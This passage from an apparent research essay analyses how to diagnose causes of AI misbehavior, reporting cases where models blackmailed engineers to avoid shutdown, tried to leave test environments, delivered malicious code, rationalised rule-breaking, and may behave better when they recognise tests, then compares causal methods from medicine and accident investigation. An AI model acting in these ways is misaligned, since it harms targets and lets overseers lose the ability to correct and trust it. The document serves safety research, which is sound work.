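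Removing suspected data and retraining is more selective. Deleting the same amount of data at random would seldom fix a model, so *q* is lower. It is still above zero because the new run may turn out well by chance and because the deleted examples usually have more than one thing in common. If a developer deletes RL episodes in which the model excused its conduct by saying its environment was simulated, the deletion will also remove many of the impossible tasks that prompted those excuses.

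Developers can also train against the symptom by rewarding good behavior in the situations where the model misbehaved. This can work whether the misbehavior came from pretraining, a faulty reward or chance, so *q*, the probability that the fix works when the diagnosis is wrong, may be almost as high as the probability that it works when the diagnosis is right.

The best evidence comes from removing a suspected cause, seeing the misbehavior stop, then restoring the cause and seeing the misbehavior return, as doctors sometimes do with a drug. When Anthropic retrained Mythos Preview to stop it writing notes to an absent reviewer, it could have run such a test by also training a second copy from the same checkpoint with the tasks unchanged. If the tasks were the cause, the notes should have reappeared in that copy.

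### Forking Mythos 5

Anthropic's remedy for biased reasoning is more alignment training. In one kind of exercise, researchers make an ordinary RL task impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle. They reward the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle.

To test the remedy, Anthropic took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's RL and trained a new branch from it with a broader set of these exercises. It compared the branch with the released Mythos 5 in 12 simulated scenarios. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average severity of biased reasoning was 5.2 at the checkpoint, 4.1 in the released model and 2.8 in the new branch.

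Because the two models share everything up to the checkpoint, nothing earlier can explain the gap between them. The checkpoint scored worse than either model trained from it, so the biased reasoning was already there when the branches separated. The comparison is therefore evidence that the fix works, but it can't show where the biased reasoning came from. Running the same scenarios on checkpoints from before RL and early in RL would help more, since it would show when the tendency appeared.

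The missing exercises were still a cause in one sense. Mythos 5 would probably have reasoned less badly if Anthropic had included them, so their omission passes the but-for test. But the absence of any other effective remedy would pass it too. The omission also doesn't easily explain why Mythos 5 was worse than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, which scored about 2.4. Anthropic had only early versions of a few such exercises when it trained Mythos 5, so Mythos Preview presumably went without them too.

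The fork is limited even as a test of the remedy, because it compares only two training runs. Unless both branches had the same total amount of RL, some of the improvement could have come from additional training of any kind.

### The two full versions

Anthropic trained two complete versions of Mythos 5, one with the few early exercises and one without. The version without them, which Anthropic released, also had updated rewards that penalized the model for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Even a large difference in behavior therefore could not be attributed to the exercises alone, and the difference Anthropic measured was small.

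The penalty is itself a plausible cause. A model that has learned not to bother people with questions might be less likely to ask whether a target is in scope. But asking does not guarantee restraint. In the ten scenarios that most often provoked GPT-6 Astra, Souly and colleagues found that it asked permission for a specific action in 82% of runs. An automated reply always told it to proceed using its best judgment, and in 44% of runs the model treated this as permission.

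Separating the effects of the two changes would require two more models, one with both the exercises and the penalty and one with neither, and several training runs of each. The fork only indirectly supports Anthropic's later view that leaving out the exercises was a mistake, because it tested a broader set than the few Anthropic had left out, which might have had a much smaller effect.

### Why newer models attack less

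Later Claude models behave much better than Mythos 5 in simulated attacks. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI agree on this but disagree about why. The table lists the share of runs in which each model misbehaved, ordered roughly from oldest model to newest.

| Model | Severe harm in a misconfigured hacking exercise (Anthropic) | Tried to leave the test environment (Anthropic) | Tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders (UK AISI) |
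|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | – |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | – |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | – | – | 0% |

Anthropic attributes the improvement to removing RL tasks that rewarded cheating and adding alignment training, but comparing the finished models can't show which change helped. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason some models try to leave the test environment more often than others.

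Some of the apparent improvement may be regression to the mean. Mythos 5 drew attention because its behavior was extreme, and after an extreme result the next one is usually closer to average even if nobody has fixed anything. This could explain the results of the misconfigured exercise, where Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 but no better than the models before it. It is a poor explanation for the attempts to leave the test environment, where both newer models did better than every older model. It also doesn't fit the biased-reasoning scores, which averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9 for models from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.8 and below 2 for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before the incidents, so it had not trained these models to pass that test. But nobody had made a diagnosis yet either, so the fall in the scores did not confirm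 one.

UK AISI raises the possibility that newer models hold back because of evaluation awareness, meaning that they recognize they are being tested. In its scenarios, Mythos 5 rarely wrote that it might be in an alignment test, while the later Claude models wrote this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models that suspect such a test generally do not attack, so the researchers could not confidently attribute the fall in attacks to better alignment.

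As a rough estimate, suppose Opus 5 were exactly as willing to attack as Mythos 5, except that it never attacked when it recognized a test. To explain the whole fall in the attack rate from 60% to 1%, it would have to recognize the test in at least 59% of runs, and that would be enough only if those were all runs where it would otherwise have attacked. If it were equally likely to recognize the test in every run, it would need to do so in about 98% of them. Less frequent recognition could still explain part of the fall.

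cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses some figures from Anthropic's own audits. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for cases where a model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. It found them in 32% of transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for the newer Mythos 5.2. These audits cover different situations from UK AISI's, so the percentages may not carry over. cheema objects that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 does not estimate how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. An experimenter could find out by suppressing the internal signal of being tested and running UK AISI's scenarios again. If Opus 5 still hardly ever attacked, recognition would be a poor explanation for its good behavior.

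Suspecting that a situation is fake can make models behave worse. In Anthropic's misconfigured exercise, models did severe harm only in runs where they concluded that something about the situation was fake. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5, and were less likely to do severe harm when they did. This looks like better conduct, but the models may also have guessed that the fake targets were there to test them.

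### Why Claude models blackmailed engineers

Anthropic has published a more detailed diagnosis of a problem it reported earlier in *Agentic misalignment*. In fictional scenarios that left models no ethical way to achieve their goals, some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for the misbehavior. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded it. It might have spread from training on other skills. Or safety training might have had gaps, so that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave. They concluded that these gaps were largely responsible.

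To reduce misconduct in tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, researchers first tried the obvious fix of fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted very similar temptations. The average rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the training answers so that the assistant also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

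Kutasov and colleagues expected training on scenarios similar to the blackmail test to "narrowly fix the symptom". Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. That result alone would have suggested that the problem was solved, but in situations unlike the training scenarios, the model misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models.

Better evidence came from a fix that followed from the diagnosis. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the blackmail tests the model acted through software tools. The researchers therefore added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to existing safety exercises. The users' requests stayed the same and the tools didn't help answer them, yet models whose training included the modified exercises improved faster on the tests. There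 would be little reason to expect faster improvement if safety training had nothing to do with the problem. However, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, calls the improvement small.

Another remedy, which involved no tools, worked much better. It was a dataset of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations lowered misconduct as much as about 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the test. So even if a gap in safety training caused the misconduct, filling it did not require tools. A remedy's success doesn't show that it supplied what was missing, because a quite different remedy may work as well.

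The evidence is stronger against one rival explanation, that the rewards in alignment training encouraged blackmail, than against the other, that the habit spread from training on other skills. When Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its alignment training on a smaller model, misconduct fell slightly and then leveled off. It should have risen if the rewards had encouraged blackmail. This experiment provides little evidence about the second explanation because it concentrated on alignment data, and Anthropic's later RL experiments also used exercises aimed at harmlessness. A fairer test would add the training on other skills and check whether blackmail became more common.

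Kutasov and colleagues also found that Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. That fits the idea that the model falls back on pretraining when it is not playing the character that safety training shaped. They suggest that the model learned what to expect of AIs largely from science fiction. In support of this, further training lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The training used documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about well-behaved AIs, though the stories were not about blackmail.

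Good stories might help whatever the origin of the bad behavior, so their success does not show that bad stories caused it. Pretraining a model without the science fiction would test this directly. Silicon Canals, a news site, reported that science fiction was the proven cause, then corrected its article in October 2026. The site also cites a footnote in which Anthropic says that later models may have read about the test during pretraining, which makes their near-perfect scores harder to interpret. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem in most of their experiments by using models whose pretraining predated the published test.

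### A fix that can tell explanations apart

Inoculation prompting leaves the bad examples in the training data and changes only the instructions that precede them. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) fine-tuned models on undesirable answers, such as code that passes the given tests but fails on other inputs, and rewrote the training prompts to ask for those answers. In all four settings they tried, the models later showed less of the bad behavior when tested without the request than models trained with ordinary prompts, and they kept most of the useful skills.

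Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), applied the method to emergent misalignment. During fine-tuning, the researchers told the model that it was a malicious, evil assistant. This almost eliminated the broad misalignment that three datasets otherwise caused, although the models still learned each dataset's narrow behavior.

These results are informative because two explanations of emergent misalignment predict different outcomes. One is that learning to write insecure code is enough to make a model malicious. In that case, a sentence in the prompt should not matter, because the model still learns to write the code. The other is that training makes the model malicious because malice would explain answers that nobody asked for. An instruction to be malicious already explains those answers, so training should change the model's general character less. Deleting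 the insecure code would fix the model under either explanation, so it could not distinguish between them.

Wichers and colleagues also found that the requests that most strongly brought out the bad behavior before fine-tuning protected best against it when used during fine-tuning. We would expect this if the request works by accounting for the behavior, but it would be harder to explain if any unusual sentence in the prompt had the same effect.

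Another possible explanation is that the model learns to be malicious only when told to be. Anyone who gave a similar instruction could then still elicit the misconduct. *Inoculation Prompting* leaves a fuller account of the mechanism to future work.

Anthropic could use the same approach to investigate Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Faulty RL tasks may have taught the model to make excuses to get past obstacles. To test this, researchers could train two branches from an early checkpoint on the same tasks, but in one branch add a line to the faulty tasks stating that shortcuts are allowed. That branch should make fewer excuses in later tests if the faulty tasks caused the tendency, but the line should make little difference if the tendency came from pretraining.

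### What would make a fix convincing

Any extra training changes a model, so a fix should be compared with a control: the same amount of training on something the diagnosis says is irrelevant. Kutasov and colleagues partly did this by repeating some of their comparisons with every dataset cut to 8,000 transcripts, and the results were similar. For the Mythos 5 fork, the control would be another branch given the same amount of additional RL on ordinary tasks.

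The fix should also help most where the supposed cause applies. If missing tools caused the blackmail, adding tools to safety training should help most in tests where the model uses tools and much less in ordinary conversation. The advice conversations improved Sonnet 4's behavior in a broader alignment assessment as well as in the blackmail tests. That is a good reason to use them, but a fix that helps nearly everywhere would have a high *q* for almost any diagnosis.

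If a remedy works, more of it usually helps more. When Kutasov and colleagues increased their best set of test-like scenarios from about 29 million tokens to 85 million, misconduct fell from about 3% to 1%. This confirms that the remedy works, but it doesn't test the diagnosis. To do that, experimenters have to vary the suspected cause. They could train branches in which none, a tenth or half of the RL tasks reward cheating, with several runs of each, and check whether biased reasoning increases with the share of those tasks.

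Finally, the effect should last through further training. Anthropic trained several copies of a small model on different alignment data, then continued training them with RL. The copies that were better behaved at the start of RL stayed better behaved than the others throughout. But that RL was meant to make the models harmless, so it was unlikely to undo the improvement. A more demanding test would continue training on a developer's full mix of tasks, including any suspected of causing the misbehavior. If those tasks still reward the misbehavior, a fix that only suppresses it should gradually wear off.

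## How medicine and accident investigation establish causes without seeing the mechanism

Doctors knew that smoking caused lung cancer decades before anyone could show what smoke did to the genes in a lung cell, and drug regulators often act on side effects that nobody can explain. Air-crash investigators can work out what a pilot did without seeing into the pilot's mind. Many of these methods also suit trained models, though some work better on a model than on a patient or a pilot, and others work less well.

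### How smoking became an accepted cause of lung cancer

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) considered two possible causes: tobacco, and air pollution from sources such as car exhaust and tarred roads. Interviewers questioned 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals and 709 patients without cancer, matched for sex and approximate age. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer had never smoked regularly, compared with 27 of the 649 men without cancer. The odds of being a smoker were therefore about 14 times as high among the men with lung cancer.

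Sick people might exaggerate how much they had smoked, or interviewers who knew the diagnosis might press them harder. One check came about by accident. Some patients whom the interviewers believed to have lung cancer turned out not to have it, and their smoking histories resembled those of the comparison group. A second kind of study avoided the problem by asking about 40,000 British doctors how much they smoked, then waiting to see who died. Hill (1965), in *The Environment and Disease*, gives the results:

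| Cigarettes a day | Lung cancer deaths per 1,000 doctors a year | Ratio to non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 1 |
| 1–14 | 0.57 | 8 |
| 15–24 | 1.39 | 20 |
| 25 or more | 2.27 | 32 |

Many scientists resisted the conclusion that smoking causes lung cancer. In 1947 Ernest Kennaway had published statistics that pointed to cigarettes, but they carried little weight because, according to *Medicine and the Public*, people did not yet accept correlations as a legitimate explanation. Thun (2005), in *When truth is unwelcome*, quotes Doll's surprise at the "great reluctance" of researchers and physicians to accept the 1950 findings. The statistician Ronald Fisher complained in *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking* (1957) that campaigners were blaming a real increase in cancer on "possibly an entirely imaginary cause". He suggested that some people's genes might make them more likely both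 to smoke and to get cancer.

In *Smoking and lung cancer*, first published in 1959 and reprinted in 2009, Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues replied that any such hidden factor would have to be at least as strongly associated with lung cancer as smoking was, and that nobody had found one. The reason is arithmetical. Suppose smoking is harmless and a gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by *r*. If a share *s* of smokers and a smaller share *n* of non-smokers have the gene, smokers will get lung cancer

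(1 + (*r* − 1)*s*) / (1 + (*r* − 1)*n*)

times as often as non-smokers. This ratio can't be larger than *r*, and it can't be larger than *s*/*n* either. To explain the 32-fold difference for the heaviest smokers, the gene would have to be at least 32 times as common among them as among non-smokers, so no more than about 3% of non-smokers could have it.

*Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of cancer in the United States* dates scientists' acceptance of the link between smoking and lung cancer to 1954. Around the same time, researchers produced tumors in mice and rabbits by painting tar from smoke on their skin. But researchers didn't show until 1996 that a chemical in smoke attaches to a tumor-suppressing gene at the same points where lung cancers often have mutations.

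Cornfield's argument is much less useful for comparing a company's successive models. The British doctors differed from one another in many ways, so a hidden factor was unlikely to match their smoking closely. When several things change in training between one model and the next, each change is as strongly associated with the misbehavior as the suspected cause. But developers can randomly choose which training runs include the suspected cause, which Doll and Hill could not do with smoking.

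### Hill's nine viewpoints

In the 1965 lecture, Austin Bradford Hill, a statistician, discussed when an association justifies a verdict of causation. Hill set aside the philosophical meaning of the word. For preventing disease, the decisive question was whether changing some feature of the environment would change how often the disease occurred, and people would not always have to wait to learn how. Hill listed nine things to consider:

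| Viewpoint | What to ask | Hill's example |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Is the effect much more common where the suspected cause is present? | Chimney sweeps died of scrotal cancer about 200 times as often as workers without special exposure to tar or oil |
| Consistency | Do different kinds of studies agree? | 29 studies that looked back and 7 that followed people forward linked smoking to lung cancer |
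| Specificity | Is the suspected cause linked to this effect and not to others? | Nickel refiners had more cancers of the lung and nose, but not of other organs |
| Temporality | Did the cause come first? | A diet may lead to a disease, or the early disease may change what people eat |
| Gradient | Does more of the cause bring more of the effect? | Lung cancer deaths rise with the number of cigarettes |
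| Plausibility | Does current knowledge suggest how it could happen? | Nothing in biology supported the first evidence that rubella in pregnancy was harmful |
| Coherence | Does the claim fit the known facts about the disease? | Lung cancer became more common as smoking did |
| Experiment | Does removing the cause reduce the effect? | People stop smoking |
| Analogy | Does something similar have a similar effect? | After thalidomide, weaker evidence would be enough to condemn another drug taken in pregnancy |

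Hill thought that none of his nine viewpoints could settle on its own whether an association is causal, and that none was indispensable. They help people judge whether any other explanation is at least as likely as cause and effect.

The case of the nickel refiners shows how much investigators can establish without knowing the mechanism. The refinery in South Wales had about a thousand workers and pensioners. Between 1929 and 1938, 16 of them died of lung cancer, compared with one expected from national death rates, and 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, compared with an expected fraction of one. Deaths from other causes were about normal. All the extra cancers were among men who worked in the chemical processes. The refinery changed some of its methods in 1923, and nobody who started work there after that year developed nasal cancer. Hill doubted that anyone would hesitate to accept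 this as proof of a grave hazard, even though no one had identified the substance responsible.

A developer could reach a similar verdict about a whole set of RL tasks if every model trained with it made excuses for breaking rules, no model trained with a replacement set did, and nothing else had changed. This would not help the developer recognize the next faulty set, just as the refinery's owners could not have used these statistics to tell whether a plant with different equipment was safe.

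Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, reassessed Hill's nine viewpoints with newer tools such as causal diagrams. They give less weight to a gradient than Hill did, because a hidden factor can easily produce one. In their simplified example, overcrowding leads people to drink more and also spreads tuberculosis, so tuberculosis could increase with drinking even if alcohol had no effect on it. They found little use for coherence and analogy. Specificity is rare, as *Important Considerations for Signal Detection and Evaluation* also notes about drug side effects. Shimonovich and colleagues suggest using a negative control instead, such as an outcome that the suspected cause could not plausibly affect. If the two are still associated, a hidden factor probably explains the association.

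Dose-response gradients and negative controls work better on models than on people. When an experimenter sets the share of faulty tasks in each training run, a confounder, such as overcrowding in a study of disease, cannot explain the gradient. As a negative control, the experimenter could check whether removing the suspected data also changes an unrelated skill, such as translating French. If it does, the new training run probably differs from the old one in some more general way.

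Plausibility is an even poorer guide to the causes of a model's behavior than it was to the causes of disease that Hill studied. Before Cloud and colleagues' experiments, few people would have believed that training on filtered lists of numbers could make a model recommend violence.

### The dispute over whether a mechanism is required

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that health scientists should base causal claims on both correlations and evidence of a mechanism, according to *Causal Pluralism in Medicine and its Implications for Clinical Practice*. Either kind of evidence can mislead on its own, because a hidden factor can produce a correlation, and a real mechanism may make no difference to the outcome if another mechanism cancels it out.

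*Causality and the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Evidence* argues that a cause can be established before its mechanism is known, and cites London's cholera epidemic of 1854. John Snow found that the death rate was 14 times as high in households supplied by one water company as in those supplied by another. Robert Koch isolated the cholera bacterium about 30 years later, and scientists needed more than a century to learn how its toxin works. If the authorities had waited to learn the mechanism, thousands more people would probably have died.

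Supporters of Russo and Williamson can answer that evidence of a mechanism need not describe the mechanism fully. Snow already suspected that a living organism from sewage was contaminating the water, which gave some reason to think the water could carry disease. This reply makes the requirement easier to meet but also weaker, since people who have seen a correlation can usually think of a possible mechanism for it.

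Hill's position in this dispute is unclear. In his 1965 lecture, he called biological plausibility something "we cannot demand". Yet he had led the first randomized trial of the antibiotic streptomycin against tuberculosis, and he did not think its good results established that the drug worked. According to *Protocol* (2025), a plan for a review of evidence on face masks, his reason was a mechanism: bacteria can become resistant.

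Acting on a mechanism without statistics on outcomes can be dangerous. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack survivors encainide or flecainide, drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats often come before sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found in 1989 that patients on these drugs died at more than twice the rate of patients on a placebo, even though the drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats. An interpretability researcher who finds a feature for deception and turns it down could make the same mistake, so the researcher also has to measure the effect on behavior.

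Knowing the mechanism matters more to a developer that wants to apply a finding to its next model than it did to Doll and Hill, whose results still hold because human lungs have not changed since 1950. Each new version of a model is a new subject with a different training history, and there are no statistics about it until people have used it.

### Finding a harmful drug among thousands of reports

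Drug regulators collect reports from doctors and patients who suspect that a drug has done harm. They usually don't know how many people took the drug without trouble, so they can't calculate how often the harm occurs. The proportional reporting ratio compares shares of reports instead. *Therapeutic class-specific signal detection of bradycardia associated with propranolol hydrochloride* uses it to study whether a heart drug slows the heartbeat too much. Here is an example with invented numbers:

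| | Reports of slow heartbeat | Reports of other problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| All other drugs | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Suppose slow heartbeat accounts for 10% of the reports about drug X (20 of 200) and 1% of the reports about other drugs (100 of 10,000), a ratio of 10. *Real-world study of adverse events associated with sodium zirconium cyclosilicate* (2025) counts a result as a signal if there are at least three cases, the ratio is at least 2, and the chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the counts depart from those expected by chance, is at least 4. In this example, the chi-squared statistic is about 137.

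A signal is a reason to investigate. *Venous Thromboembolism and Bleeding with Temozolomide-, Bevacizumab-, and Nitrosourea-Based Therapy in Glioma* (2025) treats signals as a source of hypotheses, not as measures of risk. News coverage can increase the number of reports about a drug, and the illness it treats may itself cause the symptom. The method can also miss a real effect, because if every drug in the database slowed the heart equally often, all the ratios would be about 1.

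Incident reports about AI models could be analyzed in the same way. If deleted files account for 10% of the complaints about one model and 1% of those about all others, that model deserves a closer look, even if outsiders don't know how many people use it. But the ratio would not reveal a fault that all the models share, and companies that train on similar text with similar methods may well produce such faults. A developer can calculate an actual rate for its own models, because its logs include the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

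Doctors linked thalidomide to birth defects decades before researchers found the mechanism. In December 1961 the Australian obstetrician William McBride wrote in *The Lancet* that almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken the drug during pregnancy had multiple severe abnormalities, whereas about 1.5% of all babies had abnormalities. The German manufacturer had withdrawn the drug a few weeks earlier, after a warning from the pediatrician Widukind Lenz. Researchers did not identify cereblon, the protein through which thalidomide does this damage, until 2010. In 2018 two teams showed that the drug causes cereblon to mark another protein, which developing limbs need, for destruction.

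### Stopping and restarting the drug

Even when a drug is known to cause rashes, it may not have caused a particular patient's rash. Doctors often assess single cases with a questionnaire that Naranjo and colleagues published in 1981. *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment Tool* (Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues, 2011) lists its ten questions and their scores. Three answers add two points each: the reaction began after the patient took the drug, it came back when the patient took the drug again, and nothing else could have caused it. The opposite answers each subtract one point. The other seven questions add at most one point each and cover earlier reports of the same reaction, recovery after stopping the drug, and the effect of a larger dose, among other things. A total of nine or more rates the drug as a definite cause, five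 to eight as a probable cause, and one to four as a possible cause.

Suppose a patient gets a rash after starting a drug (2 points) that is known to cause rashes (1 point). A doctor confirms the rash (1 point) and finds no other possible cause (2 points), and the rash clears up when the patient stops taking the drug (1 point). The total is 7, or "probable". If the patient takes the drug again and the rash returns, two more points make the case "definite". Many complaints clear up by themselves, so recovery after stopping the drug may be a coincidence. It is less likely that the rash would also return by coincidence when the patient restarts the drug. But if the reaction was severe, restarting the drug may be too dangerous.

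The World Health Organization's monitoring center in Uppsala, Sweden, sorts suspected drug reactions into categories without using points. A case is "certain" if the timing is plausible, neither the patient's illness nor other drugs can explain the event, and the event subsides when the patient stops the drug and, if necessary, returns when the patient restarts it. A "probable" case does not require restarting the drug. In a "possible" case, the illness or another drug could also explain the event, and in an "unlikely" case, the timing makes a connection improbable. Two more categories cover cases with missing or contradictory information.

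Experts who use such methods often disagree. Gallagher and colleagues had seven assessors use Naranjo's questions to score 40 suspected drug reactions in children. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.45, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On another 40 cases it was 0.44. The researchers also designed a flowchart for the same task. On the first 40 cases it raised kappa only to 0.48, but the assessors called the reaction definite in 125 of 280 assessments, compared with 8 of 280 with Naranjo's questions. On the second 40 cases, kappa for the flowchart was 0.60, though the assessors were also its designers. *Imputation of adverse drug reactions* (Varallo, Planeta and colleagues, 2017) compares ten such methods because the verdict varies with the method.

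A similar test would be useful for AI incidents. Several investigators could read the same transcript separately and choose from a fixed list of explanations. If they disagreed as much as these assessors did, one investigator's verdict would deserve little trust. Agreement would mean less if the investigators were copies of the same model, since they would probably make the same mistakes.

A doctor can test whether a drug caused a rash by stopping the drug and then restarting it in the same patient. The same test is easy to run on a model when the suspected cause is in its input, because one run has no aftereffects on the next. It is much harder when the suspected cause is in the training data, because retraining without a dataset produces a different model.

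### Why courts ask whether a risk has doubled

In a civil case, the plaintiff usually has to show that the defendant's product more likely than not caused the illness. Some US courts apply this standard using the relative risk, *R*, which is the rate of the illness among people exposed to the product divided by the rate among people who were not. Out of every *R* cases among exposed people, one would have occurred anyway, so the share of extra cases is (*R* − 1)/*R*, which is more than half when *R* is greater than 2.

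Hill reports that cigarette smokers die of lung cancer nine to ten times as often as non-smokers, so about 90% of their lung cancer deaths are in excess of the non-smoker rate. The death rate from coronary thrombosis, a blocked heart artery, was at most twice as high in smokers. Under this rule, a smoker with lung cancer could win and one with coronary thrombosis would lose, although Hill thought there was good evidence that smoking caused both.

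Under this rule, a small difference in *R* can also change the outcome for every plaintiff. All of them win if *R* is 2.1, including the 48% who would have become ill anyway, and all of them lose if it is 1.9, including the 47% who would otherwise have stayed well. *The social justice dilemma of liability allocation in medical damage* (2026) calls the 50% threshold arbitrary when harm has several causes.

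In 1988 the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins objected that an exposure may cause more cases than the extra ones. Suppose 150 of 1,000 workers exposed to a chemical get a disease by age 70, and only 100 would have got it by then without the chemical. The relative risk is 1.5 and a third of the cases are extra, so a court that required a doubled risk would reject every claim. But the chemical might also have brought on the disease ten years early in the 100 who would have got it anyway, and so harmed all 150. The number of workers ill at 70 would be the same whether or not it did. If the chemical protects nobody, the share of extra cases, (*R* − 1)/*R*, is therefore only a minimum for the share of cases it harmed, and a relative risk below 2 does not show that the chemical probably left a particular sick worker unharmed.

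Another complication is that causes can act together. *Educational note* describes how smoking and oral contraceptives may combine with other factors to cause a heart attack in a younger woman. If the absence of either one would have prevented the heart attack, both were causes, so the percentages of cases attributed to each cause can add up to more than 100.

The fraction (*R* − 1)/*R* is also the lower bound on the probability of necessity for a change in training. Greenland and Robins's objection applies there too, because a training change can make misbehavior earlier or worse without making it more common. Suppose a model that would have attacked after 300 actions instead attacks after 70. A test that records only whether the model attacked within 1,000 actions would give a relative risk of 1. Experimenters can avoid this by recording when each attack began and how far it went.

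### What made sense to the pilot

Investigators of human error often have no statistics, because each accident is different, so they have to explain one person's actions from recordings, wreckage and interviews. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* that actions that look foolish afterward usually made sense to the person at the time. To avoid hindsight bias, he argues, the investigator should reconstruct moment by moment what the person could see, what they were trying to do and what else demanded their attention, and leave out whatever became known later. In his view, saying that the pilot should have noticed the warning explains nothing, because the investigator still has to find out why the warning did not stand out.

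This method suits a model's transcript well because the transcript can include every word the model received, in order, while a cockpit recorder captures only sounds and a flight data recorder only instrument readings. But Dekker's starting point relies on our knowledge that people generally want to land safely. A model's conduct may make no sense in its situation. For example, Mythos Preview wrote notes to a reviewer who did not exist, which made sense only in light of its training on other tasks. An investigator who insisted on finding a reason in the situation would probably have invented one.

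In the substitution test, which the psychologist James Reason helped popularize in the 1990s, investigators consider whether a colleague with similar training and the same information would probably have acted differently. If not, replacing the person won't prevent another accident, and they should look for causes in the equipment, procedures or organization. The test is mostly a thought experiment with people, but anyone with access to the models can run it on them. In UK AISI's simulated exercises, Mythos 5 often tried to deliver malicious code and Opus 5 almost never did, so the situation alone did not produce the attacks.

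The test can go wrong for models if the substitutes have the same flaw. A pilot's colleagues grew up in different families and learned from different instructors, but one company's models share much of their training. If all of them attacked, investigators would blame the situation when the cause might lie in that shared training. Running another copy of the same model wouldn't help, because it would be like asking the same pilot again.

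The other problem is that a substitute may behave well because it recognizes the test, as the later Claude models may have done in UK AISI's exercises. Pilots in a flight simulator also know that nobody can die. Lung cancer researchers, however, did not have to worry that observing people would change how their tumors grew.

### EgyptAir Flight 990

On October 31, 1999, a Boeing 767 flying from New York to Cairo crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 217 people on board. At Egypt's request, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigation agency, led the inquiry. The NTSB issues a finding of "probable cause", and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

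According to the NTSB's *EgyptAir Flight 990* (2002), the relief first officer was alone in the cockpit when he disconnected the autopilot, cut the engines to idle and put the plane into a dive. He quietly said "I rely on God" 11 times. The captain hurried back, asked what was happening and got no answer. The left and right elevators, the surfaces on the tail that raise or lower the nose, then moved in opposite directions. The NTSB concluded that the captain, who repeatedly said "Pull with me," was pulling back on his controls while the relief first officer pushed forward and shut down the engines.

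The investigators examined four mechanical failures in depth. None would have produced the movements on the flight recorder, and pilots could have recovered the plane from any of them. Tests showed that two pilots of similar size to the captain and first officer could force the elevators apart as recorded. The captain's voice was about 65% higher in pitch than in routine flight when he asked for help, while the first officer's voice showed no significant sign of greater stress. The NTSB found that the first officer's control inputs were the probable cause, but said the reason for his actions "was not determined".

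The Egyptian Civil Aviation Authority rejected this finding. It objected that the NTSB had no evidence of a motive and had settled on suicide before considering the alternatives. It also pointed to damaged rivets in the elevator mechanisms of this plane and other 767s. David Learmount reported in *Flight International* that the Egyptian team thought it plausible that two of the devices that move the elevators had failed, but could not confirm it. He called the two conclusions "completely at odds" and wrote that the sides agreed only about the plane's flight path.

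The first officer's words were weaker evidence than they seemed. They were first translated as "I place my fate in the hands of God", which sounds like a farewell. The Egyptian team explained that people in Egypt often use the phrase when they begin an everyday task. To judge what it indicated, investigators would need to know how often pilots said it on flights that landed safely.

The NTSB had a stronger case about who moved the controls, because the recorded movements were consistent with two pilots working against each other and with none of the failures it had examined. The official finding did not call the crash a suicide, and the missing motive would be a fair objection to doing so. Investigators can establish that a pilot's actions caused a crash without establishing why he acted.

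Investigators can rule out only the mechanical failures they consider. Air India Flight 171 crashed shortly after takeoff in June 2025, killing 241 of the 242 people on board. In July 2026 a minister told India's parliament that investigators had so far found no defect in the locking mechanism of the plane's fuel switches (Xinhua, *Indian gov't says no defects found in fuel switch*, 2026). That finding makes one mechanical explanation less likely, but it does not show what either pilot did or intended.

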